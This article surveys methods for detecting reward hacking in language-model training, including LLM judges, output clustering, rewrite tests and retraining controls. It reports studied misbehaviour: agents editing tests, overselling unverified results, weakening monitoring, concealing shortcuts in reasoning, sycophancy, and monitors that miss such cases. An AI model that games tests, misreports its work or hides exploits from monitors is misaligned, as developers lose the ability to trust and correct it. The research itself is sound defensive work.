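An LLM judge does better when one output is enough to show that something is wrong, for instance when an agent rewrites the test it has to pass. A judge can catch such an exploit even if it occurs once in 10,000 outputs, which is far too rare to form a cluster. But when exploits are rare, the judge's false alarms can greatly outnumber the real cases. Clustering does better when every output looks ordinary and only the frequency of a pattern has changed.

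### How a judge reaches a verdict

The judge's prompt contains the output under review, a rubric that explains what counts as an exploit and how to score it, and usually the task. The judge writes out its reasoning and returns a score. The developer then flags every output whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

Some rubrics are a single paragraph. In *RH-Detect*, Quan and colleagues have the judge decide whether the model pursued a metric in ways "misaligned with the intended task", and list broad examples such as tampering with tests and sycophancy. Other rubrics give the judge a procedure to follow. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 real coding agent sessions, has a rubric for "overselling", where the agent makes its work sound better than it is. The judge collects every claim the agent made to the user, looks for evidence in the record, and decides whether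 a reasonable user would be misled. For example, "All tests pass" counts as overselling if the agent never ran the tests. The researchers had a language model draft the rubric, tried it on 100 random sessions, and rewrote it after checking the flagged cases themselves.

Three numbers measure how well a judge works. Suppose it scores five exploits at 95, 85, 70, 55 and 20, and five honest outputs at 60, 30, 10, 5 and 5, with a threshold of 50.

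- The **true-positive rate** is the share of exploits that the judge flags, here four of five, or 80%.
- The **false-positive rate** is the share of honest outputs that it flags, here one of five, or 20%.
- The **AUC** is the probability that a random exploit scores higher than a random honest output. The exploit has the higher score in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5.

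Raising the threshold to 65 would lower the true-positive rate to 60% and the false-positive rate to zero. The AUC would stay the same, which makes it convenient for comparing judges, but a developer still has to choose a threshold, and the right one differs between judges. When four judges labelled the same 2,272 agent runs for *Incident-Arena* (2026), one called many more runs suspicious than the others did. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used the threshold at which its judge flagged 5% of honest outputs, which requires a set of outputs already known to be honest.

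### False alarms when exploits are rare

If a share $p$ of outputs contain an exploit, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The judge with the fewest false alarms in *RH-Detect* was Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It flagged 2.2% of honest outputs, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged about 89% of exploits. With those rates, 10,000 outputs would produce these flags:

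| Share of outputs with an exploit | Exploits flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% (as in the benchmark) | 4,539 | 108 | 98% |
| 2% | 178 | 216 | 45% |
| 0.8% | 71 | 218 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 220 | 4% |

The lower rates are the realistic ones. In one public dataset of coding sessions, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9%. The best model in Gray Swan's tests cheated in 0.8% of runs.

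A second judge can remove many of the false alarms. In the study of coding sessions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed every case that the first judge had rated severe. It wrote the strongest argument that the agent had done nothing wrong, then decided whether to overturn the verdict. If a second judge dismissed 90% of false alarms and kept 95% of real cases, the 0.8% row would contain about 67 real cases and 22 false alarms, so 75% of the flags would be correct.

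That calculation assumes the two judges make different mistakes. Judges from different companies often agree. On *BAITBENCH*, a Claude judge and a GPT judge gave the same verdict on 176 of 180 runs by GPT-5.4. This is reassuring if both are right, but it also means the second judge rarely corrects the first. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) hides the first verdict from the follow-up judge that can downgrade a case, which at least keeps that verdict from influencing the second one.

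The same paper reduces false alarms by requiring direct evidence of a way around the evaluation, of the agent's intent, and of an actual or intended effect on the grade. This is sensible for agents that cheat deliberately, but it would exclude many habits that a model picks up unintentionally in training, such as saying "indeed" in answers about colour.

Clustering produces false alarms too, but they take less time to dismiss. A reviewer can reject a harmless cluster after reading a few of its members, but has to check 218 unrelated flags one by one.

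### Which exploits judges recognise

*RH-Detect* combines eleven public datasets, with 92,761 rows in six categories of exploit. The test of judges used only 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets, and about half of the transcripts contained an exploit. Sycophancy occurs only in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions, so the test did not cover it.

| Judge | AUC | Accuracy | False-positive rate |
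|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 93.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (five datasets) | 0.960 | 91.7% | 9.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 89.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 86.1% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 75.3% | 35.3% |

None of these was a frontier model in late 2026, so a developer with a better judge can probably expect better results.

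Qwen, Gemini and the two Llama models were most accurate on examples of tampering with the code that computes the reward, at 98% to 100%. All of those examples came from an arithmetic puzzle like the one Ward and colleagues used, so a judge with a broad instruction would probably have caught the deleted check that their narrow detector missed.

The four judges were also 90% to 92% accurate on deception and 79% to 92% accurate on gaming an evaluation, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program. They were least accurate, at 54% to 72%, on interference with the surrounding software, such as changing a time limit. That category had at most 43 examples.

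Accuracy was 91% to 95% on style exploits, such as padding an answer with praise or extra words. The test made some of these easier to recognise than they would be in practice, because one of the datasets states the flawed measure in the prompt. For example, a prompt might explain that a recommendation letter's score depends partly on how many positive words it contains, so the judge can infer why the letter is full of superlatives. A developer who doesn't know that a reward model gives higher scores to answers containing "indeed" can't give the judge that information.

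The same four judges did worse on the two datasets of long records of agents using tools. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of exploits they flagged was about 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets also differ in subject and in how people labelled them, so length may not be the only cause.

An LLM judge's accuracy depends on which parts of the record it can read. When Quan and colleagues removed the model's written reasoning, the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950 on a sample of 800 transcripts, while that of a much smaller Qwen judge rose from 0.779 to 0.849 on a larger set. Both judges did poorly when they saw only the reasoning. The final answer alone may not be enough either. On one *BAITBENCH* task, all 41 cases that the judges agreed on depended on what the agent had done while working, not on anything directly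 visible in its code.

Some exploits leave almost no evidence in the text. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on problems with leaked answers or faulty graders, and the models learned to exploit these while writing reasoning that concealed the shortcut. A judge that reads only this reasoning has little evidence of the exploit, so gradient fingerprints are better for detecting such cases.

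### Whether it helps to see several outputs together

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested whether judges improve when they can compare outputs. Their benchmark, TRACE, is unrelated to the method of the same name that cuts a model's reasoning short. Claude Opus 4.5 invented the benchmark's 517 records of coding agents, and three software engineers checked them. Exploits appear in 268 of the records and span 54 types.

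The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it read one record at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. This rate is a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 score for finding exploits and the F1 score for recognising honest records, not the share of exploits caught. A judge that called every record honest would score about 33%, and one that tossed a coin would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 did worse than a coin toss on single records. Excessive caution probably explains the low scores, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which never flagged an honest record but missed most of the exploits.

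The prompt may explain part of the low score. *RH-Detect* includes the same 517 records, and its published totals imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite classified at least 68% of them correctly when reading them one at a time. That model was much cheaper, but its prompt listed broad kinds of exploit, whereas Deshpande and colleagues deliberately withheld their list of types.

Every model tested still did better with groups. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, improving by 34 percentage points from single records to groups of ten. The judges also got better at naming the type of exploit, and most of that improvement came from going from one record to five. They named the type best when 90% of the records in a group were honest, which is promising for rare exploits. Grouping apparently gives the judge examples of normal work, much as reference outputs do for clustering.

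The judges could usually name mechanical exploits such as edits to tests, with scores of roughly 0.6 to 0.95. Scores fell to between 0 and 0.4 for exploits that depend on context, such as leaked information or misuse of a tool. Deshpande and colleagues read a sample of the judges' reasoning and found a few common reasons why the judges missed exploits. The judges relied on the user in the record, who had often accepted the work without noticing the problem. They excused agents that openly described their actions. They also attributed deliberately poor solutions to bad engineering.

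### Habits that no single output reveals

The strongest evidence for comparing outputs comes from training runs with a deliberately flawed reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Qwen model with an LLM judge's score as the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a fixed layout. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus.

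The researchers then compared several ways of finding out when the exploit began, without revealing the bonus. An LLM monitor that examined each training step in isolation raised an alarm in only three of the six runs, missing all three on medical questions. In a run where the model learned to praise itself, the alarm came 146 steps before the exploit started, so the monitor was probably reacting to something else. Giving the monitor the reward scores didn't help.

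The alternative was an agent that could look through the whole training log. It worked in these steps:

1. Compare answers from early and late in training.
2. Propose a habit that might explain the rising reward.
3. Write a program to measure how common the habit is.
4. Narrow down the training step at which it took off.
5. Check high-scoring answers, and raise no alarm if no explanation holds up.

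With the better of two underlying models, this agent detected the exploit in all six runs. Its estimates of when the exploit started were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the run with the fixed layout. Anthropic's general coding agent, Claude Code, also found all six exploits from the same logs, though its estimates were less accurate. So access to many outputs seems to matter more than the specialised design.

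Wang and colleagues compared stages of one training run, which is much closer to the developer's problem than comparing finished models. They did not test clustering, but their agent does a similar job, using an LLM to propose what has changed instead of an algorithm to group the answers. All six runs contained an exploit, so the study could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a clean run. The exploits also became very common, and an agent that reads samples might overlook one that stayed at 1%.

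### Using clusters to instruct a judge

Clustering can reveal a category of exploit that an LLM judge can then look for. Zhong and colleagues, who built Hodoscope, tested this in two ways.

When first shown one of the "git log" commands from the SWE-bench test and asked whether the behaviour was suspicious, Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step". Once told about the known exploit, it immediately recognised the problem. This was a single trial, and the judge saw only the command, not the agent copying the answer afterwards. But it shows that a strong model can overlook an exploit it has not been told about.

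The second experiment used the coding tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, which an agent can pass only by cheating. The basic prompt already told the judge to look for cheating and never to accept changes to the tests. Zhong and colleagues then added six examples from Hodoscope's clusters, with comments explaining what was wrong with them. One showed an agent inserting a variable for "specialized behavior in tests". Choosing the examples took less than ten minutes.

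| Judge | AUC, basic prompt | AUC, with examples | Exploits caught, basic prompt | Exploits caught, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The last two columns give each judge's results at a 5% false-positive rate. The examples helped the two older models, though GPT-4o-mini remained useless at that rate. With the examples, GPT-5.4-mini missed 42% of exploits, up from 14% without them. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples made this stronger judge focus on particular patterns and rely less on its own broader reasoning. They tried only one set of six examples, so a different set might have done less harm.

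The two experiments involved different kinds of exploit, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A capable model can recognise editing tests and adding special cases as cheating without examples. Looking through a project's history is often legitimate, so the judge needed to know why it was wrong in this case. A cluster is therefore most useful to a strong judge when it reveals an exploit that looks innocent. A developer could keep the broad prompt and run a separate judge for the new category, though this would add some false alarms. The second judge's results can also help measure how the behaviour changed over training.

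Wong and colleagues found that penalising detected exploits in training can leave undetected ones in place, which is a risk if developers also use a judge's verdicts as a penalty.

### Asking the model to announce its exploits

A developer can also get a list of exploits by asking the model for one. Before the real training run, the developer does a trial run with an added instruction that tells the model to look for unintended ways to earn reward, and to write "CHEAT:" and an explanation before using each one it finds. Reinforcement learning rewards thorough searching. Afterwards, the developer searches the outputs for "CHEAT:", checks which exploits are real, fixes the tasks or the grader, and repeats the trial until no new exploits appear. The real run then uses the normal prompt.

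This method needs no reference outputs and no description of the exploit, and each announcement comes with an explanation. It should work best for exploits that require planning, such as replacing a test. A model can learn to flatter people without reasoning about flattery, and then there is no announcement to find. The model is also unlikely to mention a behavior it had before the trial. Announcements are harder to check in ordinary conversation, because nobody can run a test to see whether users would reward an invented citation. There is very little evidence so far on how well the method works, even on coding tasks.

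### Comparing the methods

| | Clustering | Judge reading single outputs | LLM agent comparing training stages | Self-announced exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed beforehand | Suitable reference outputs | At least a broad idea of cheating | The task and a log of the training run | None about the exploit, but control of training |
| Exploit visible only across many outputs | Yes, if the representation captures it | Usually not | Yes | Only if the model is aware of it |
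| Rare exploit | Needs perhaps 20 examples | One example can be enough, among many false alarms | Untested | Possible, if the trial run finds it |
| Main cost | Summarising every output | Judging every output | Repeated searches of the log | At least one extra training run |
| Human review | A few outputs from each growing cluster | Every flag, or a sample | The agent's explanation and evidence | Every kind of exploit announced |

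Clustering can cost more than an LLM judge. In *RH-Detect*, each judge cost less than $5 to run on all 5,021 transcripts, or less than a tenth of a cent per transcript. Hodoscope's summaries cost about 0.3 cents per agent action. A more careful judge can cost far more, though. The study of real coding sessions, for example, used Claude Opus 5 at a high reasoning setting, with up to 16,000 tokens for each verdict.

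Once a developer has enough labelled examples, a small trained classifier can be much cheaper than either an LLM judge or clustering. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter classifier that matched a frontier judge's AUC at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, the classifier relied mostly on the agents' written reasoning, and 23% of exploits went undetected when this text was reworded. Trained detectors may also fail on unfamiliar data. When Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen judge on five datasets and tested it on the sixth, its average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

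Human time may well cost more than any of this computation. Hodoscope leaves the final decision about each behaviour to a person, an approach its developers consider particularly suitable for open-ended exploration. A judge can make thousands of decisions without help, but people still have to write its rubric, check a sample of its verdicts and set the threshold. For a fine-tuning run, it seems best to use a broad judge on every output and also cluster the outputs, since the judge's summaries of what each answer did can be used for both.

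## How can a new cluster be shown to be reward exploitation?

A cluster that has grown since fine-tuning is worth investigating, but growth alone doesn't show reward exploitation. A developer also has to show that the cluster grew more than any fine-tuning would have made it grow, that the behaviour raises reward, that the reward caused the growth, and that the behaviour is unwanted. OpenAI's investigation of the goblins came close to showing all of this, but it started from a word that a researcher had noticed rather than a cluster. The example here is the invented cluster of answers praising the user's plan, which grew from 30 to 120 of 2,000 outputs.

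### Growth beyond ordinary fine-tuning

Some changes follow almost any further training. To account for them, a developer can fine-tune a second copy of the same starting model on the same prompts for the same time, leaving out only the suspected ingredient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used such a control to study changes in a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The copy trained only on correct answers was the control.

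The original Qwen model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control 78.6%, and the copy trained only on harmful answers 62.3%. A comparison with the original would blame the harmful answers for a fall of about 25 percentage points, but training on correct answers already came with a fall of 8.5. (This test had only 35 questions, so the 8.5 points could be noise.)

The same correction applies to clusters. If the praise cluster has 50 outputs in the control, 120 should be compared with 50, and $z$ falls from 7.5 to about 5.5. If the control has 100, $z$ is 1.4, and most of the growth needs no special explanation.

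Kaplan also measured how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. Each model answered every question twice, and the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. For questions about self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the 5% expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness. The LLM that classified the answers contributed 2% to 16% of the variability, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier would.

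Kaplan treated each question as the independent unit because answers to its six paraphrases are correlated, and a clustering analysis should do the same. Measurements of the same unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a developer should generate outputs from both versions of the model on the same setup.

The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 standard errors. For self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama. With 2,000 independent outputs from each version and a single cluster chosen in advance, a cluster at 1.5% would have to grow to about 2.8% to be detected that often. A developer who finds no growth should report the smallest change the test could detect at this rate, because smaller growth could easily have been missed.

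Whether the model reasons before answering mattered more than any of this. The table shows the change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, in percentage points relative to the control.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

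The same weights produced both columns. With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the control. Clustering its final answers would probably have found nothing either, so outputs are worth collecting with reasoning on and off. Kaplan tested only two small models and trained them on example answers, so how well reasoning hides habits learned from rewards is still an open question.

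### When a judge's errors cancel

A developer may want an LLM judge to confirm that a behaviour has become more common. Kaplan argues that the judge need not be very good, because biases that affect both versions equally cancel in the comparison. This is nearly right for a judge that sometimes recognises the behaviour. If a share $p$ of outputs contain it, a judge with true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR flags a share

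$$m = p\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR}$$

The change between versions is then

$$m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}} = (p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}})(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})$$

If a judge flags 89% of exploits and 2.2% of honest outputs, a rise in the true exploit rate from 1% to 5% increases the share of outputs it flags from 3.07% to 6.54%. Both measured rates are higher than the true ones, but the measured rise of about 3.5 points is close to the true rise of 4.

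If the judge can't detect the exploit at all, it flags outputs with the word "indeed" exactly as often as outputs without it. TPR then equals FPR, and the measured change is zero even if "indeed" goes from 1% of answers to 60%. Kaplan acknowledges this exception. It is a serious one in a search for unknown exploits, because judges are most likely to miss those.

The cancellation also fails if the judge catches a smaller share of exploits in the later version, the risk Hu and colleagues warned of. If the true exploit rate rises from 5% to 15% while the judge's true-positive rate falls from 90% to 30%, the judge catches exploits in 4.5% of outputs both times. People would have to label a sample from each version to discover this.

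Counting cluster members avoids part of the problem because the cluster can grow without anyone recognising the behaviour as bad. But the embedding also misses some behaviours, as the sycophancy example showed.

### Measuring reward uplift by rewriting answers

The obvious test of whether praise raises reward is to compare the average reward inside and outside the cluster, but this doesn't separate the effect of praise from other differences. If the averages are 3.1 and 2.4, the gap may be due to praise, but the answers in the cluster may also be longer, or people who describe their plans may ask questions that are easier to answer well. Comparing answers to the same prompt, as OpenAI did with the goblins, removes the differences between prompts but leaves the other differences between answers.

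A better test changes the attribute and as little else as possible. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model rewrite each sampled answer twice, once so that it has attribute $A$ and once so that it lacks it. The reward model's bias towards $A$ is the average difference in reward over prompts $x$ and pairs $i$:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[R(x, y^i_{A=1}) - R(x, y^i_{A=0})\right]$$

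This is the reward uplift. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the same pairs as a stand-in for human opinion:

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_i\, J(x, y^i_{A=1}, y^i_{A=0})$$

Here $J$ is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that adding it raises the reward on average, but the judge prefers the version without it more often. For example, if adding praise to four answers changes their rewards by +0.8, +0.5, −0.1 and +0.4, the uplift is 0.4. If the judge prefers the version with praise in one pair and the version without it in the other three, $J(A)$ is 0.25.

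A model asked to rewrite an answer to add praise may also make it longer or smooth its grammar. Because the method rewrites both versions, changes that the rewriter makes to every answer should largely cancel. Wang and colleagues also told the rewriter to keep the length and content about the same, and used three rewriters from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) for the later checks. An uplift that appears with several rewriters is less likely to come from one rewriter's habits. These precautions still can't guarantee that only the attribute changed.

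In their study, an LLM read sampled answers with their rewards and proposed attributes that the high-scoring answers shared. It then varied the most promising proposals over several rounds. Because this procedure tries many attributes, the researchers retested the remaining ones on new prompts and required a p-value below 0.05, after a Bonferroni correction, for both the reward model and the judge. They also removed duplicates and attributes that did not seem undesirable. A final test on unused prompts required significance at 0.01 after combining the results from the three rewriters.

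### What the rewrites revealed

The tested reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Of the 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 showed significant effects for both the reward model and the judge. Four of the other seven did not significantly raise reward, even though all 17 had passed the earlier check. The stricter final test may partly explain this, but the result is still a good reason to test on fresh prompts.

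The strangest confirmed bias was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. It was found by chance, because one sampled answer contained a typing error that led the LLM to propose "contains typographical errors". Typographical errors lowered reward by 0.40 and repeated words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spacing raised it by 0.91. The next round narrowed this to triple spaces.

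A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about events that had never happened. The reward model gave higher scores to answers with an unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they tested their own description, "specific hallucinated details". Its uplift was 2.52, but the judge preferred the invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. A cluster's label can be too narrow in the same way, so a developer should also test more general descriptions of what its members share.

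The uplift can depend heavily on the prompts. Lists raised reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, which is indistinguishable from zero. A developer who tested lists on the broad mixture would wrongly conclude that they don't exploit the reward. The test should use the kinds of prompt on which the cluster grew.

Plausible explanations often fail such tests. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, asked language models why one of two answers had received a higher reward. An explanation passed if adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer raised its reward and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowered its reward. GPT-4o's explanations passed only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Models that the researchers had trained on the results of such checks reached 38% to 48%. Some failures may be due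 to bad rewriting, but a plausible label is not enough to show that a cluster is reward exploitation.

For the praise cluster, the two-way check would remove the praise from the 120 answers and add praise to answers outside the cluster that respond to similar prompts. The size of the uplift is hard to interpret without knowing how much rewards usually vary between answers to the same prompt. GRPO divides by this spread, so an uplift of 0.4 has a strong influence if those rewards typically differ by 0.1, but little if they differ by 5.

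Some exploits don't allow a minimal rewrite. If an agent copied its solution from the project's history, there is no nearly identical run in which it did the work honestly. The developer can instead block the shortcut and run the task again, as the Commit0 team did.

An uplift also doesn't show that any model will learn the behaviour. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may never write text that a reward model wrongly favours, and triple spaces seem a likely example. Their method can find uplift for behaviours that don't become more common, so it complements clustering, which can find behaviours that become more common without any uplift.

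### Did the reward cause the growth?

A behaviour can earn reward and become more common without the reward causing the increase. For example, a model may give more praise because it copied this from example answers, or because praise tends to accompany something else that earns reward.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, analyse the second possibility with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. Let $s$ be the amount of a trait in an output, $T$ its average over all outputs, and $\omega$ the factor by which one training step changes an output's probability. Then

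$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The second term covers traits whose score for a given output changes as the model changes, such as the model's internal activity. This term is zero for traits of the text itself, because a flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. Suppose 10% of answers contain praise, and one training step makes those answers 1.2 times as probable on average. The covariance is 0.1 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.02, so the share of answers containing praise rises to 12%.

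The equation holds whatever the reason for the factor of 1.2. The reward may favour praise, or answers with praise may happen to be more accurate. To show this, Soubki and colleagues built a toy model with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each. The reward depended on an action's quality and not on the trait. The trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality, and rarer when it was negatively correlated.

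They then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and only correct answers earned reward. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 questions with wrong suggestions and checked how much more often it chose a wrong answer when that answer was suggested. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The changes predicted by the Price equation closely matched the measured ones.

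The rewriting test can miss a model that has learned to copy answers suggested in its prompts. If only the suggestion changes and the answer stays the same, the reward also stays the same, so agreement has no measured effect of its own. But the suggestions in this case were right half the time, so copying them earned more reward on average than guessing among four options. A developer would reasonably call this an exploit, and the flaw is in the training prompts, not in the scoring.

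Tracking the cluster across checkpoints can rule out some causes. If the praise starts to spread at step 50 and a new reward signal only takes effect at step 200, that signal did not start it. If the praise starts to spread after the signal takes effect, that is weaker evidence that the signal caused it, since several things may change at once.

Tracking the same clusters under different rewards helps show whether one is reward exploitation. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. Under their first two rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established. They then switched to a reward based on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model, which proved harder to exploit. They summarised 81,000 transcripts, clustered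 the summaries, grouped the clusters into 14 types of strategy, and tracked the mix of strategies through training in five configurations. A strategy that grows under one reward but not another is a good candidate for a direct test.

A developer can test this by training again without the suspected signal, keeping the starting model, prompts and other settings the same. If the praise cluster reaches 120 with the signal and stays near 30 without it, the signal caused most of the growth. Several pairs of runs are better than one, because runs differ by chance. To save computation, the developer could restart from the last checkpoint before the growth began.

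Paired runs can detect small influences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a judge's traits can pass to a model only through the judge's scores. Both runs in a pair start from the same model and receive the same main reward, but use different judges. Comparing the two runs largely cancels the effect of the main reward, which made it possible to study a signal that was only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect. A single comparison of outputs before and after training could easily miss such a small signal. The cancellation is most exact at the start of training, because the two models soon produce different outputs and learn from them.

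If a habit comes from example answers, removing the reward signal will not stop it, and deleting the suspicious examples may not either. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) looked for the origin of odd traits in a version of Google's Gemini trained only on example answers, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the example answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. Replacing the examples is therefore a better test of their influence than deleting them. Engels and Nanda could not identify which properties of the examples carried the traits.

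Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to describe quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. Apollo Research argues that developers need to identify these pressures to correct the root cause of misaligned traits. Applied to a growing cluster, the framework would divide the growth among its causes, whereas the covariance in the Price equation gives only the total.

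Until such methods are established, a developer can combine rewriting with retraining:

| Does rewriting show an uplift? | Does the growth stop without the signal? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The reward for this attribute caused the growth |
| No | Yes | The attribute accompanies something else that the signal rewards |
| Yes | No | The attribute earns reward, but another cause is enough to spread it |
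| No | No | The cause is elsewhere, for example in the example answers |

### Deciding whether the behaviour is unwanted

Even the first row of that table can describe a success, since a model that learns to explain its steps because explanations earn reward is doing what the developer intended. Whether a behavior is a success or exploitation depends on what people want, which counting, rewriting and retraining can't measure.

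An LLM judge can't settle the matter either. It acquired its preferences in training, like the reward model, and may share some of its flaws. When the two disagree, it isn't always obvious which is right. Wang and colleagues confirmed 10 biases, one of which appeared when users wanted support for a conspiracy theory. The reward model favoured answers that suggested a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress, and the judge preferred answers that didn't. The researchers had checked by hand that the remaining attributes were undesirable, but another reviewer might find the suggestion considerate. When users wanted help with unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers describing the mistakes that lead to discovery. Few developers would defend that, but some would welcome its preference for a checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police.

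How often a phrase appears can also matter. The reward model favoured ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!", and the judge showed no significant preference against it. The phrase is harmless in a single answer but becomes a tic when it ends every answer, and a judge that compares only two answers at a time cannot detect the difference.

Kaplan avoided such disputes by using only questions on which all reasonable reviewers would agree about the aligned answer. That works for a test planned in advance, but a developer can't choose which clusters will grow. It seems best to show several reviewers pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without, hide which earns more reward, and tell them how common the behaviour has become. The reviewers should include people who resemble the users, since a developer's staff may tolerate habits that annoy users or dislike some that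 users need.

### Why the search has to start again

Having confirmed an exploit, a developer will normally change the reward and train again, and the new reward may lead to a different exploit, as when the length penalty in Lamparth's experiment made a model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. That model, a small Llama, learned from the Skywork reward model with this penalty:

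$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment set the penalty coefficient $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8, with four runs for each value. With $\lambda = 4$, a 150-token answer loses 6 points. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the model's stated confidence and its accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the harm. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change even with the penalty, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the harm.

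Removing a bias from the reward leaves the model under the same pressure to score highly. If the reward no longer favours long answers but still favours confident ones, training makes the model's answers more confident. Lamparth calls this bias substitution and distinguishes it from overcorrection, in which the answers get worse without another bias growing.

Testing the reward model alone can't distinguish these outcomes. Such tests usually use a fixed set of answers, but a model trained on the corrected reward may produce quite different ones. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on the fixed set, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it. Lamparth also surveys 30 published corrections, none of which was reported with the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed rather than moved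 elsewhere.

The same doubt applies to the work of He and colleagues, who used their explanations to find biases in a reward model and retrain it. The retrained model did better on benchmarks of reward exploitation, but those benchmarks test the reward model, and a language model trained against it could still exploit something else.

Lamparth recommends optimising against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting answers. This covers only the substitute exploits that researchers thought to measure. Clustering the new outputs could help find others. Ideally, this would include comparisons with outputs from both the model trained on the old reward, to show what the correction changed, and the model from before either run, to reveal any exploit that both rewards encourage.
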